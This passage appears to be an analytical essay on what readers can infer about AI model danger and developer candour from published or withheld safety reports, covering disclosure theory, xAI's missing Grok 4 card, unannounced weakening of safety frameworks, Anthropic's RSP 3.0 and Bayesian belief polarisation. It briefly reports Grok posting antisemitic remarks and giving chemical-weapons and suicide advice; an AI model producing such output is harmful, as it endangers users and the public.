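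A small start-up that releases its first model may well not have tested it for biological weapons risks, so observers learn little from the absence of results. They can infer more when a company with thousands of employees and a published safety framework reports nothing, because it is more likely to have run the tests.

Dye's uninformed managers are also less to blame for their ignorance than a developer with no safety results. A manager may not yet know how the year will turn out, whereas a developer usually has no results because it chose not to test. Readers who learn that a company never tested its model should think worse of the company but leave their estimate of the model near the average. If they learn that it tested the model and hid the results, they should think worse of the model too.

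These theories also predict that managers will disclose less bad news than they do. Smith cites research by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that models of voluntary disclosure could not explain how often managers forecast poor results. One likely reason is that the models assume managers care only about the current share price. A manager may instead want a reputation for openness, or fear a lawsuit for withholding information. Anthropic has a similar reason to admit faults because it has promised regular risk reports, and readers who catch it hiding something in one report will distrust the next.

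### Readers who trust silence too much

Unravelling requires sceptical readers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested experimentally whether people are sceptical enough. One player, the sender, had private information and could disclose it to another, the receiver, or withhold it. The experiment also recorded the players' beliefs, including how senders expected receivers to act.

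Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback.

In the example of five developers who can all publish at no cost, suppose readers are too trusting and always assume a silent developer has a quality of 2.5. The developers of quality 1 and 2 then stay silent. Their average quality is 1.5, so readers overrate them by an average of one point, and nothing in the market corrects the mistake.

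Observers of AI safety rarely get repeated feedback. To learn from experience, they would have to find out what withheld reports contained, which usually takes a leak, an investigation or a late publication. Participants in laboratory experiments may also be poor stand-ins for people who read system cards professionally. Specialists at other companies were suspicious enough when xAI released a model without a system card in July 2025.

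### Grok 4's missing card

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a system card at about the time its chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, collected the reactions of safety researchers at rival firms.

Boaz Barak, of OpenAI, pointed out that xAI had published nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities. He wrote that its chatbot gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was "unclear if any safety training was done". Samuel Marks, of Anthropic, wrote that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own but, unlike xAI, at least did something to assess safety before release and documented what they found.

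Barak's conclusion was easier to defend than Marks's. Barak claimed only to be uncertain, and he had both the missing card and the chatbot's behaviour as evidence. Marks could see that xAI had documented nothing, but not whether it had tested anything. Both men worked for xAI's competitors, which Barak acknowledged, but that matters little for the missing card because anyone could check whether it had been published.

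Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no dangerous-capability evaluations. His reply made xAI look more diligent but less candid. Readers could learn little about Grok 4 from xAI's silence if the company had no results, but if it had results and chose not to publish them, readers had reason to suspect that the results were bad. In the example of ten developers, a reader who learns that a silent developer has results should lower the estimate of its model from 2.6 to 1.5.

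That drop would be too large if the developer had another reason not to publish, such as being in a hurry. xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the launch, and it reports tests of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The card supports Hendrycks's statement that xAI ran such tests. It is weaker evidence against Marks's complaint, which was about what xAI had done before the release. Before the card appeared, an anonymous researcher on LessWrong had tested the chatbot and found "no meaningful safety guardrails", and the card came too late to protect people who had already used it.

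Marks also wrote that xAI had broken with the practice of other major developers. This matters because a missing card is strong evidence only where publication is normal. If careful developers launch without a card 5% of the time and careless ones 50% of the time, a missing card is ten times as likely from a careless developer. A reader who was 50% confident that a developer was careless would then become 91% confident. If the rates were 30% and 60%, the same reader would become 67% confident.

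Google and OpenAI had already weakened that norm in the spring, when Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1. Google described its early release as experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need its own card. Either explanation could be sincere, and both companies published a good deal about safety that year. But each exception made it more plausible that a careful developer would launch without a card, which made xAI's omission weaker evidence against xAI.

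### Warnings that leave out the reassuring results

Critics of xAI suspected that it was hiding bad news, but a developer that wants others to take a danger seriously has a reason to hide good news. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) studies two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

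The paper describes a trap in which both labs set their thresholds for action too high because each fears losing its position in the race. Even a compelling warning then doesn't lead them to act together. The paper also finds that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning look more severe, which gives a rival that suspects exaggeration an excuse to carry on.

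Suspicion that a lab is withholding results can greatly weaken the evidence it reports. Suppose each test for a danger raises an alarm 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't, and a lab shows its rival three alarms. If the rival believes the lab ran only three tests, three alarms are 27 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so a rival who initially put the probability of danger at 10% raises it to 75%. If the rival instead thinks the lab ran ten tests and would have shown it any three alarms it found, the evidence is weaker, because ten tests would produce at least three alarms 99% of the time if the danger were real and 32% of the time if it weren't. The ratio falls to about 3, and the rival raises its estimate from 10% to only about 25%.

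The rival would react the same way to an honest lab if it could not tell that the lab had run only three tests. A lab that wants its warnings to work therefore has to prove that it left nothing out. According to the paper, warnings are most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. This condition is awkward for an industry that keeps many of its methods secret. It also suggests that warnings work best between companies that could soon find the danger on their own and so have the least need for them.

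### How companies describe changes to their promises

Developers can also change the promises they publish in their safety frameworks. A reader who checks a new system card against the current framework will not notice that last year's framework required more. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers tell readers what they have changed.

The study, from the Oxford Internet Institute, covers every public version Zhu could find of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the accompanying changelogs and announcements. Seven developers had at least two versions to compare. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For each material change, Zhu checked whether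 someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Companies gave some account of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, the companies clearly announced 140, or 36%. They gave a partial indication of another 134, for example by saying that safeguards had become less prescriptive without saying which ones. They did not mention the remaining 118 at all. The figures for seven of the twelve revisions show how much companies differ:

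| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
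| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

Some of the unannounced changes were significant. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI research as a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, compared with 2020–2024. It removed the doubling and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version of its policy left only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and this change was not among the twelve items in the changelog.

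Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. In the eight revisions where companies gave an account of what changed, they failed to announce 70% of such changes clearly, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Companies announced the strengthening changes clearly more often in seven of those eight revisions.

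This bias distorts the overall picture less than the percentages suggest. In the eight revisions that companies published an account of, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. Among the changes that companies clearly announced, 69% did. Someone who read only the companies' accounts would still have learned that companies were mostly weakening their commitments, but not which ones or how many.

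Zhu does not infer bad intentions. The people who write changelogs may be proudest of the new measures they have introduced. Claude models did much of the initial coding and all of the repeat coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed from the final codes on whether a company had announced a change clearly or only partly. They matched much more closely on whether the company had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Counting by section of the framework instead of by commitment lowers the 30% to 20% and the 64% to 49%.

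Companies that listed more separate changes tended to leave fewer unannounced, and the length of the explanation made less difference, but eight revisions are too few for a precise estimate. A *redline* is a marked-up copy that shows every edit, so no change goes unannounced. Anthropic is the only one of these developers to publish redlines, and it did not publish one for its largest revision.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

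Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic explained the change openly and at length. It argued that if only careful developers stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy made a weaker promise, but it also introduced the periodic risk reports, which have given outsiders much of what they know about the company's mistakes.

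The explanation covered the main change better than the smaller ones. According to Zhu, it left out that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also left out that the commitments on security audits had moved to a separate compliance document. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of that document, so outsiders can read its changelog but can't check it against those versions.

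Critics who care about safety judged the main change harshly. A promise to pause protects the public only if the company keeps it when pausing means losing ground to competitors. An exception for close competition therefore removes the promise in the situation people wanted it for. In their view, Anthropic gained years of trust from the earlier pledge, then dropped it before ever having to act on it.

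The critics can also point to the rest of the industry. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks in general. The same four companies had also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said of new systems that companies were "planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes beyond the index's finding, since a company can drop a promise to pause without planning to release something unsafe.

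Four broken pledges are partly the same piece of evidence, because once one developer makes its promise depend on its competitors, the others have a stronger reason to do the same. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that companies abandon 10% or 80% of their inconvenient pledges. Four independent reversals would favour the 80% figure by about 4,000 to 1. If all four had a single cause, they would favour it by only 8 to 1, which would still raise the reader's confidence in it from 50% to 89%.

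### How the AI Safety Index grades the companies

The Future of Life Institute's index turns such criticism into grades. Seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the evidence. The institute averaged the grades but did not publish the individual ones.

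| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | D- |

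Anthropic came first overall, and its grade had not fallen since December, although the reviewers wanted it to "reverse the RSP 3.0 walk-back". They also gave it the highest mark of any company for sharing information. People can evidently think a company breaks its promises and still find it more open than its rivals.

The grades depend heavily on judgement, and several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. A different panel might have given higher grades, or might have marked Anthropic down further for the broken pledge. The ranking is probably more reliable than the letter grades, because a strict reviewer can lower every company's grade without changing the order.

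Readers who counted only broken promises could overlook developers that never published a full safety framework, and the low grades also correct for this. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published none, so they had no framework pledges to weaken. If observers punish developers for revising frameworks and ignore those that never write them, companies will learn to promise nothing. They could also write promises too vague to break, which is one possible reading of DeepMind's decision to remove the doubling from its threshold.

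Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggested that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had put anything lasting in its place. California and the EU require developers to explain changes to their frameworks, but Zhu points out that a general statement can satisfy both sets of rules. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. The EU's AI Office already receives each update within five business days, so it could count the changes itself.

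### When a revision shows bad faith

Companies should revise their safety frameworks when they learn something. When Anthropic wrote the first version of its framework in 2023, nobody knew which tests would still be useful three years later. A company that never changed its framework would end up following rules it knew to be wrong.

The timing of a revision is useful evidence of whether a developer is acting in good faith. Suppose a developer acting in good faith loosens its pledge in 30% of years, however close its models are to a dangerous threshold. A developer acting in bad faith does so in 10% of years while the threshold is far away and the pledge doesn't restrict it, and in 80% of years once the threshold is near. A reader who initially put the chance of bad faith at 50% should lower it to 25% if the developer loosens the pledge while the threshold is far away, and raise it to 73%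 if the developer does so when the threshold is near.

Anthropic's timing counts somewhat against it, because it loosened the pledge in the same month that it fell back on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. But having to rely on a survey would also give an honest company a reason to rethink a policy built on thresholds, since it could no longer tell with confidence when a model had crossed one. Honest developers may therefore also revise their commitments more often near a threshold, which would make the timing weaker evidence than the example suggests.

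Readers can also ask whether the company's reason was new. Anthropic had competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen the risk of pausing alone when it made the pledge. Its best defence is that it hoped other developers or governments would adopt similar limits, and learned by 2026 that they had not. That was new information, and it fits the White House's support for a moratorium on state AI laws. But this defence also implies that the original pledge depended on a hope that readers may not have known about.

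Observers can also compare how many commitments a revision strengthens with how many it weakens. A company that is learning should find that some of its rules were too strict and others too lax. Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 fits this pattern, with ten commitments strengthened and six weakened. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy strengthened four and weakened, removed or relocated 56. Its 26 additions, including the risk reports, make up for only some of this, because a commitment to report on a danger doesn't oblige the company to stop.

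Much of the disagreement about version 3.0 is about how likely Anthropic was to pause under the old policy. If Anthropic would have a significant lead in 25% of the cases where a pause was needed, and would keep its new promise in 80% of those, the new policy would produce a pause in 20% of the cases where one was needed. A reader who thought Anthropic had a 70% chance of keeping the old pledge under real competition should conclude that the world has become considerably more dangerous. A reader who put that chance at 20% has lost no protection, and may give Anthropic some credit for admitting how weak the old pledge was.

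The new promise will be hard to hold Anthropic to if the company alone decides whether its lead is significant. Anthropic could make the promise easier to judge by stating in advance how it will measure the lead and letting an outside evaluator report whether the condition holds.

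## How the same report can raise one reader's trust and lower another's

Two people could read version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and reasonably draw opposite conclusions about the company if they had different opinions of the pledge it replaced. Safety reports can divide readers in the same way. Observers' beliefs *converge* if evidence moves them closer together, and *polarise* if the same evidence moves them in opposite directions. Two careful readers who follow Bayes' rule can polarise over a single report, so polarisation doesn't prove that either reader is biased.

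### When shared evidence brings readers together

In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people with different initial beliefs watch the same stream of data indefinitely, their forecasts of the rest of the stream will converge, as long as neither rules out anything the other considers possible (QuantEcon, *Merging of Opinions*). Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes people who meet this condition as "not too opinionated".

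Take two invented readers, Ruth and Tom. Ruth thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer's model is dangerous, and Tom thinks there is a 5% chance. Both know that the developer is candid, and that after each round of tests it publishes an alarm with probability 0.9 if the model is dangerous and 0.1 if it isn't. If the rounds are independent, each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by nine for both readers:

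| Alarms so far | Ruth's probability of danger | Tom's probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5% |
| 1 | 97% | 32% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 81% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 97% |

They begin 75 points apart and end less than 3 points apart. Even if Tom had begun at one in a million, seven alarms would have taken him to 83%. If he had begun at zero, no number of alarms could have moved him, because nine times zero is zero.

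Ruth and Tom agree so quickly because they have the same opinion of the developer and its tests, and differ only about the model. People who argue about AI companies rarely share both of those opinions.

### One alarm, two readers

Now suppose that Ruth and Tom are unsure about the developer too. It may be candid, as before, or it may be strategic and publish alarms when they suit its business, which happens with probability 0.6 whether or not the model is dangerous. Both readers start at 50% that the developer is candid. The developer then publishes one alarm. (These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real company.)

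To update her trust, Ruth first works out how likely a candid developer was to publish an alarm, given her own view of the danger:

0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74

A strategic developer would have published one with probability 0.60. Ruth began at even odds on candour, so her trust is now

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.60) = 55%

Tom does the same sums with his own view of the danger:

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

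0.14 / (0.14 + 0.60) = 19%

The alarm slightly raised Ruth's trust in the developer and greatly lowered Tom's. Tom was nearly sure that the model was safe, so he expected a candid developer to publish reassuring results. Ruth thought danger was more likely, so she expected a candid developer to publish an alarm. Neither made a mistake, and before the alarm they disagreed only about how likely the model was to be dangerous.

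Ruth and Tom both still come to think the model is more likely to be dangerous. Averaged across the two kinds of developer, the probability of an alarm is 0.75 if the model is dangerous and 0.35 if it is safe, so an alarm roughly doubles each reader's odds of danger. Ruth goes from 80% to 90% and Tom from 5% to 10%. Tom ends up a little more worried about the model and much less trusting of the company.

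With these numbers, an alarm raises the trust of anyone who already thought danger was more than 62.5% likely and lowers the trust of everyone else. This may explain part of the dispute over Anthropic's warnings. Critics in the White House saw steady progress in a competitive market, so a warning of catastrophe would have looked suspicious to them even if they had known nothing about Anthropic's motives.

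However, this distrust is only as well founded as the estimate of danger it rests on. If a critic distrusts Anthropic because its warnings seem exaggerated, and then decides they are exaggerated because Anthropic can't be trusted, the critic has counted the same belief twice.

### Surprising claims and the people who make them

Tom's reaction is a case of a more general pattern. In a model that Bovens and Hartmann (2003) developed, listeners update their beliefs about a claim and its source together. A reliable witness reports the claim whenever it is true and never when it is false. An unreliable witness reports it with a fixed probability, true or not. A single report raises a listener's trust in the witness only if

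prior probability of the claim > chance that an unreliable witness would report it

Anyone who reports something improbable therefore loses trust at first, but can regain it if others independently report the same thing. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 10% likely, is 50% confident in each witness, and thinks an unreliable witness would make the claim half the time:

| Independent witnesses who report the claim | Listener's belief in the claim | Listener's trust in each witness |
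|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% |

The first developer to report a new kind of danger has no other developer's findings to support its claim. Readers may believe it less than they would if it reported the same danger a year later, after three competitors had found it too.

Trust recovers this quickly only if the witnesses are independent. Madsen, who compared people's judgements with this U-shaped path, also studied witnesses who are only partly independent because they share a background. A second report from such a witness should restore less trust. Several news stories about one system card, for example, count as a single witness.

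### What an outside test changes

Ruth and Tom may get closer to agreement if an outside tester checks the alarm. Suppose both accept that the tester will confirm the danger with probability 0.95 if it is real and 0.05 if it isn't. If the tester confirms it, each reader has to estimate how likely each kind of developer would be to raise an alarm that is then confirmed.

For Ruth, the sums are:

- candid developer: 0.80 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.685
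- strategic developer: 0.6 × (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 0.462
- trust: 0.685 / (0.685 + 0.462) = 60%

For Tom, they are:

- candid developer: 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0475
- strategic developer: 0.6 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.057
- trust: 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.057) = 45%

Tom's belief in the danger has risen from 10% to 68%, and he now sees why a candid developer might have published the alarm. His trust is still below the 50% he started with, because he thinks there is a fair chance the alarm was false. A second independent confirmation would raise his trust to 59%, almost level with Ruth's.

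The tester would also have brought them closer together by failing to confirm the danger:

| | Ruth's trust in the developer | Tom's trust in the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 50% | 50% |
| After the alarm | 55% | 19% |
| After the tester confirms it | 60% | 45% |
| If the tester fails to confirm it | 28% | 15% |

Even proof of the danger couldn't raise either reader's trust above 60%, because a strategic developer would often have published the same alarm. Proof that the model was safe would lower that trust to 14%. With these numbers, a developer that expects outsiders to check its warnings can lose much more trust from a false alarm than it can gain from a true one. This gives a strategic developer a reason to publish fewer alarms, which should make alarms more believable in general.

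The test persuades Tom only if he trusts the tester. If he thinks the tester would confirm the danger regardless, he learns nothing from the confirmation and stays at 19%. Ruth still moves to 60%, so the test leaves them further apart than before.

Moderate suspicion of the tester reduces the report's effect almost as much. If Tom thinks there is a 50% chance that the tester would confirm anything, his trust in the developer rises only from 19% to 22%. His confidence that the tester is honest falls from 50% to 12%, because he thought an honest tester was very unlikely to report this result. So an evaluator's independence matters most to the readers who were most sceptical of the developer, who are also the most likely to take an unwelcome result as evidence against the evaluator.

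For his trust to recover, Tom also has to remember why he distrusted the developer. His trust was only 19% after the alarm because he believed the model was probably safe, so evidence that it was dangerous should restore much of that trust. If he remembers only that he distrusts the company, and treats this as unrelated to the danger, the evidence will persuade him that the model is dangerous but leave his trust at 19%. People who read dozens of reports over several years may well forget why they came to distrust a company, and their distrust would then outlast the evidence for it.

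### Why more reports may not settle it

Ruth and Tom could also wait for more reports. If the developer published 100 independent reports on the same model and 60 were alarming, both readers would become practically certain that it is strategic, because a candid developer would have published about 90 alarming reports if the model were dangerous and about 10 if it were safe. Both would also expect the next report to be alarming with probability 0.6. But a strategic developer's reports contain no information about the danger, so Ruth would return to an 80% probability that the model is dangerous, and Tom to 5%.

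The readers now agree on future signals, in line with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, but they disagree about the danger as much as they ever did. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) distinguishes this kind of agreement from agreement on the underlying facts. Economists who study a policy, for example, care more about what the policy will do than about what the next estimate of its effects will be. Similarly, readers of system cards could agree exactly on how often next year's models will misbehave in staged tests and still disagree about whether anyone should worry.

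Ruth and Tom would have reached the same result even if they had begun 99% sure that the developer was candid, since 100 reports are easily enough to overturn that belief. But they would have thought that result unlikely at the start. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for any standard model in which people know how to read the signals, adding a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty about how to read them can leave both people nearly certain that they will disagree for ever.

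A very long record removes luck as an explanation. Say Ruth expects a dangerous model to set off 90% of alarms and Tom expects 80%, though each allows a slight chance of being wrong. If the long-run rate turns out to be 90%, Ruth sees exactly what she predicted. Tom has to choose between two explanations he had thought very unlikely: the model is dangerous and the tests are a little more sensitive than he believed, or it is safe and the tests are far too sensitive. His conclusion depends on which one he had thought more likely, and more data of the same kind won't help him choose. Ruth can therefore be confident that a long record will lead her to the truth but won't do the same for Tom.

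Agreement doesn't always break down like this. In a standard example, it depends on how unlikely people consider big surprises. If they consider them extraordinarily unlikely, as a normal distribution implies, a little uncertainty causes only a little disagreement. If they consider them more likely, as with a Pareto distribution, the disagreement can be large and permanent. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a case in which two people's final beliefs differ whatever sequence of signals they see.

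Acemoglu and colleagues also show that the two people's beliefs can become very close and stay that way for a long time before diverging. Observers of AI companies who agree after a few dozen reports may therefore not keep agreeing. People tend to interpret the rough picture from early reports in the same way, but they may disagree about the finer details that emerge later.

A longer record can even reverse how readers interpret a signal. Inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country will suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they find it at every site they visit, they will start to suspect their instruments. Readers may come to doubt alarming safety reports in the same way. After seeing the same warning in every system card for three years without any disaster, one reader might conclude that the tests are oversensitive, while another might conclude that all the models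 are dangerous and the world has been lucky.

### When moving apart is reasonable

People who see the same evidence can rationally move in opposite directions, although psychologists have often treated this polarisation as a failure of reasoning. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when it should and shouldn't happen. If two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they must move in the same direction, whatever they believed beforehand. They can move in opposite directions if something else also affects the evidence and they disagree about it. In the paper's example, two spectators see an unfinished chess game in which white is winning. They draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player because they disagree about who is playing white.

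When Ruth and Tom judge the developer's candour, their interpretation of the alarm depends on their beliefs about the danger, which play the same role as the colours in the chess example. When they judge the danger, it depends on their opinion of the developer's candour, which was the same for both at the start. They couldn't have polarised about the danger in any case, because the strategic developer was as likely to publish an alarm about a safe model as about a dangerous one. Even if they had completely distrusted the developer, they would have ignored the alarm rather than taken it as a sign of safety.

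Ruth's and Tom's estimates of the danger would move further apart only if one of them thought that a strategic developer exaggerates the powers of harmless models and hides the real dangers of others. Suppose such a developer publishes an alarm with probability 0.7 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is dangerous. If Ruth is 80% sure that the developer is candid, an alarm raises her estimate of the probability of danger from 80% to 93%. If Tom is only 20% sure, it lowers his from 5% to a little under 4%. Critics who see safety warnings as advertising may have something like this in mind, though many claim only that the warnings are worthless as evidence.

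Jern and colleagues ran simulations to find out how common reasonable polarisation might be. They examined three structures in which a second factor affects the evidence and filled in the probabilities at random, 20,000 times in each simulation. The two simulated people moved apart in 5% to 12% of cases. Random probabilities are a poor guide to how often this happens in real disputes, but the results show that it doesn't require a carefully constructed example.

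In a 1991 experiment, the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same account of a real breakdown that had been safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents that it wasn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns in any system and judged a system by whether it contained them, while the opponents thought a safe system wouldn't break down at all. Readers of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report could split similarly over the eleven-month gap in the company's filters. Those who expect every company to make such mistakes will be glad that Anthropic found this one, while those who expect a careful company to avoid them will be alarmed.

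None of this excuses every case of polarisation. Under Bayes' rule, people can't know in advance which way the evidence will move them, because if they did, they should have moved already. *Rational Polarization*, a paper in the Philosophical Review, points out that polarisation must therefore be irrational on standard assumptions if people can predict it. The paper goes on to reject those assumptions and to defend some predictable polarisation, but the standard rule is still a useful check on a reader's fairness. Ruth and Tom both pass it:

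| | Chance the reader gives to an alarm | Trust after an alarm | Trust after a reassuring report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 67% | 55% | 39% | 50% |
| Tom | 37% | 19% | 68% | 50% |

Tom balances his suspicion of alarming reports by giving the developer credit for reassuring ones, and Ruth does the opposite. A reader who calls every alarming report a marketing stunt and every reassuring one a cover-up would lose trust in the developer whatever it published, and so would fail the check. An admirer who sees courage in every alarming report and competence in every reassuring one would also fail, because the admirer's trust would rise whatever the developer published.

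### What experiments have found

In the best-known experiment on polarisation, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave two invented studies of the death penalty to 48 Stanford students, half of them strong supporters and half strong opponents. One study suggested that the death penalty deterred crime and the other that it didn't. The students then rated how far their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. On average, the supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable and the opponents 1.7 points less favourable. Each group also thought the study that supported its view was better.

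Jern and colleagues show that unbiased students could have reacted like this. In their example, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty works, but she thinks that most experts disagree with her and that researchers who hold a mistaken view tend to find support for it. When she reads one study on each side, she can attribute the opposing one to the experts' bias, and her confidence rises to about 88%. Bob, who believes the reverse, goes from 20% to about 12%. The results can't rule out that the students reasoned this way, though Jern and colleagues don't claim that they did.

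The experiment may not have shown polarisation at all. It had no group that saw different evidence, and it relied on the students to report how much they had changed. In three larger experiments, Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, measured people's opinions beforehand, randomly assigned them to see different information, and compared the groups afterwards. The table shows how people moved when they saw evidence against their own side:

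| Topic | Participants | Supporters who saw opposing evidence | Opponents who saw supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter gun laws | 2,122 | Support fell by 7 percentage points | Support rose by 2 points |
| Raising the minimum wage | 1,169 | Preferred wage fell by $1.70 an hour | Preferred wage rose by $0.60 |
| Whether the death penalty deters crime | 686 | Belief fell by 0.36 points out of 7 for each study | Belief rose by 0.31 points for each study |

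In every case, people moved towards the evidence, though the gun-law opponents' small shift could easily be chance. Guess and Coppock report 24 estimates across the three experiments, of which 23 match the direction of the information and 11 are statistically significant. *Errata*, a later list of corrections, changes two headcounts and a few minor figures but none of the conclusions.

One group of 118 people in the death-penalty experiment saw the same mix of evidence as the Stanford students. When asked how their views had changed, supporters and opponents in this group also reported moving apart, by even more than the students had. But the comparison between groups showed that the evidence moved supporters and opponents in the same direction. People who say a report hardened their opinion may therefore be wrong about its effect on them, so there is reason to be cautious about commentators'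 accounts of how a system card changed their minds.

These results don't rule out polarisation. Averages can hide a minority who moved in the opposite direction, and one mixed pair of minimum-wage videos left opinions more spread out than a neutral pair did. An earlier study, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that polarisation after mixed evidence was real but infrequent. People can also move in the same direction without getting closer together. If a death-penalty supporter and an opponent both shift that way by about a third of a point, the gap between them stays the same.

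The experiments are also compatible with the example of Ruth and Tom, whose views of the danger moved in the same direction while their views of the developer moved in opposite directions. Guess and Coppock mainly measured beliefs about the topic. When the people who saw the mixed evidence rated the studies, supporters and opponents of the death penalty each thought the study that supported their side was better done, as the students had in 1979. An experiment that measures only whether people accept the facts could miss a large disagreement about whether to believe the source.

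Jern and colleagues also tested whether people polarise when they should. They asked 417 people to diagnose a patient who had one of four invented diseases, grouped into two classes. Each person saw how common the diseases were, then saw two contradictory test results. In one version, the result against the likelier class pointed to a very rare disease, so the sensible response was to dismiss it and become more certain of the original diagnosis. Among people prompted to consider which result was more accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Without the prompt, the most common response was to become less certain. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support" for their theory. The results suggest that some people reason like Tom and Ruth, but that many would need help with the arithmetic.

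### Discounting a report because of who paid for it

Research on doctors is more relevant to whether readers should believe a company's own tests. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs to a national sample of internal medicine specialists. They randomly varied each trial's rigour and what the summary disclosed about its funding. The doctors noticed differences in rigour, but they were also less willing to believe and act on a trial if industry had paid for it. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down more and less rigorous industry trials by similar amounts.

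This worried the researchers, who thought that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility", according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012). Readers who want to judge AI safety reports on their evidence would agree. But a rigorous trial or a well-designed safety test is weaker evidence if the company may have hidden less favourable results.

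Companies have given doctors grounds for this suspicion. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* notes that industry-funded trials report positive conclusions more often than other trials do, and that documents from lawsuits have shown that companies selectively reported favourable results.

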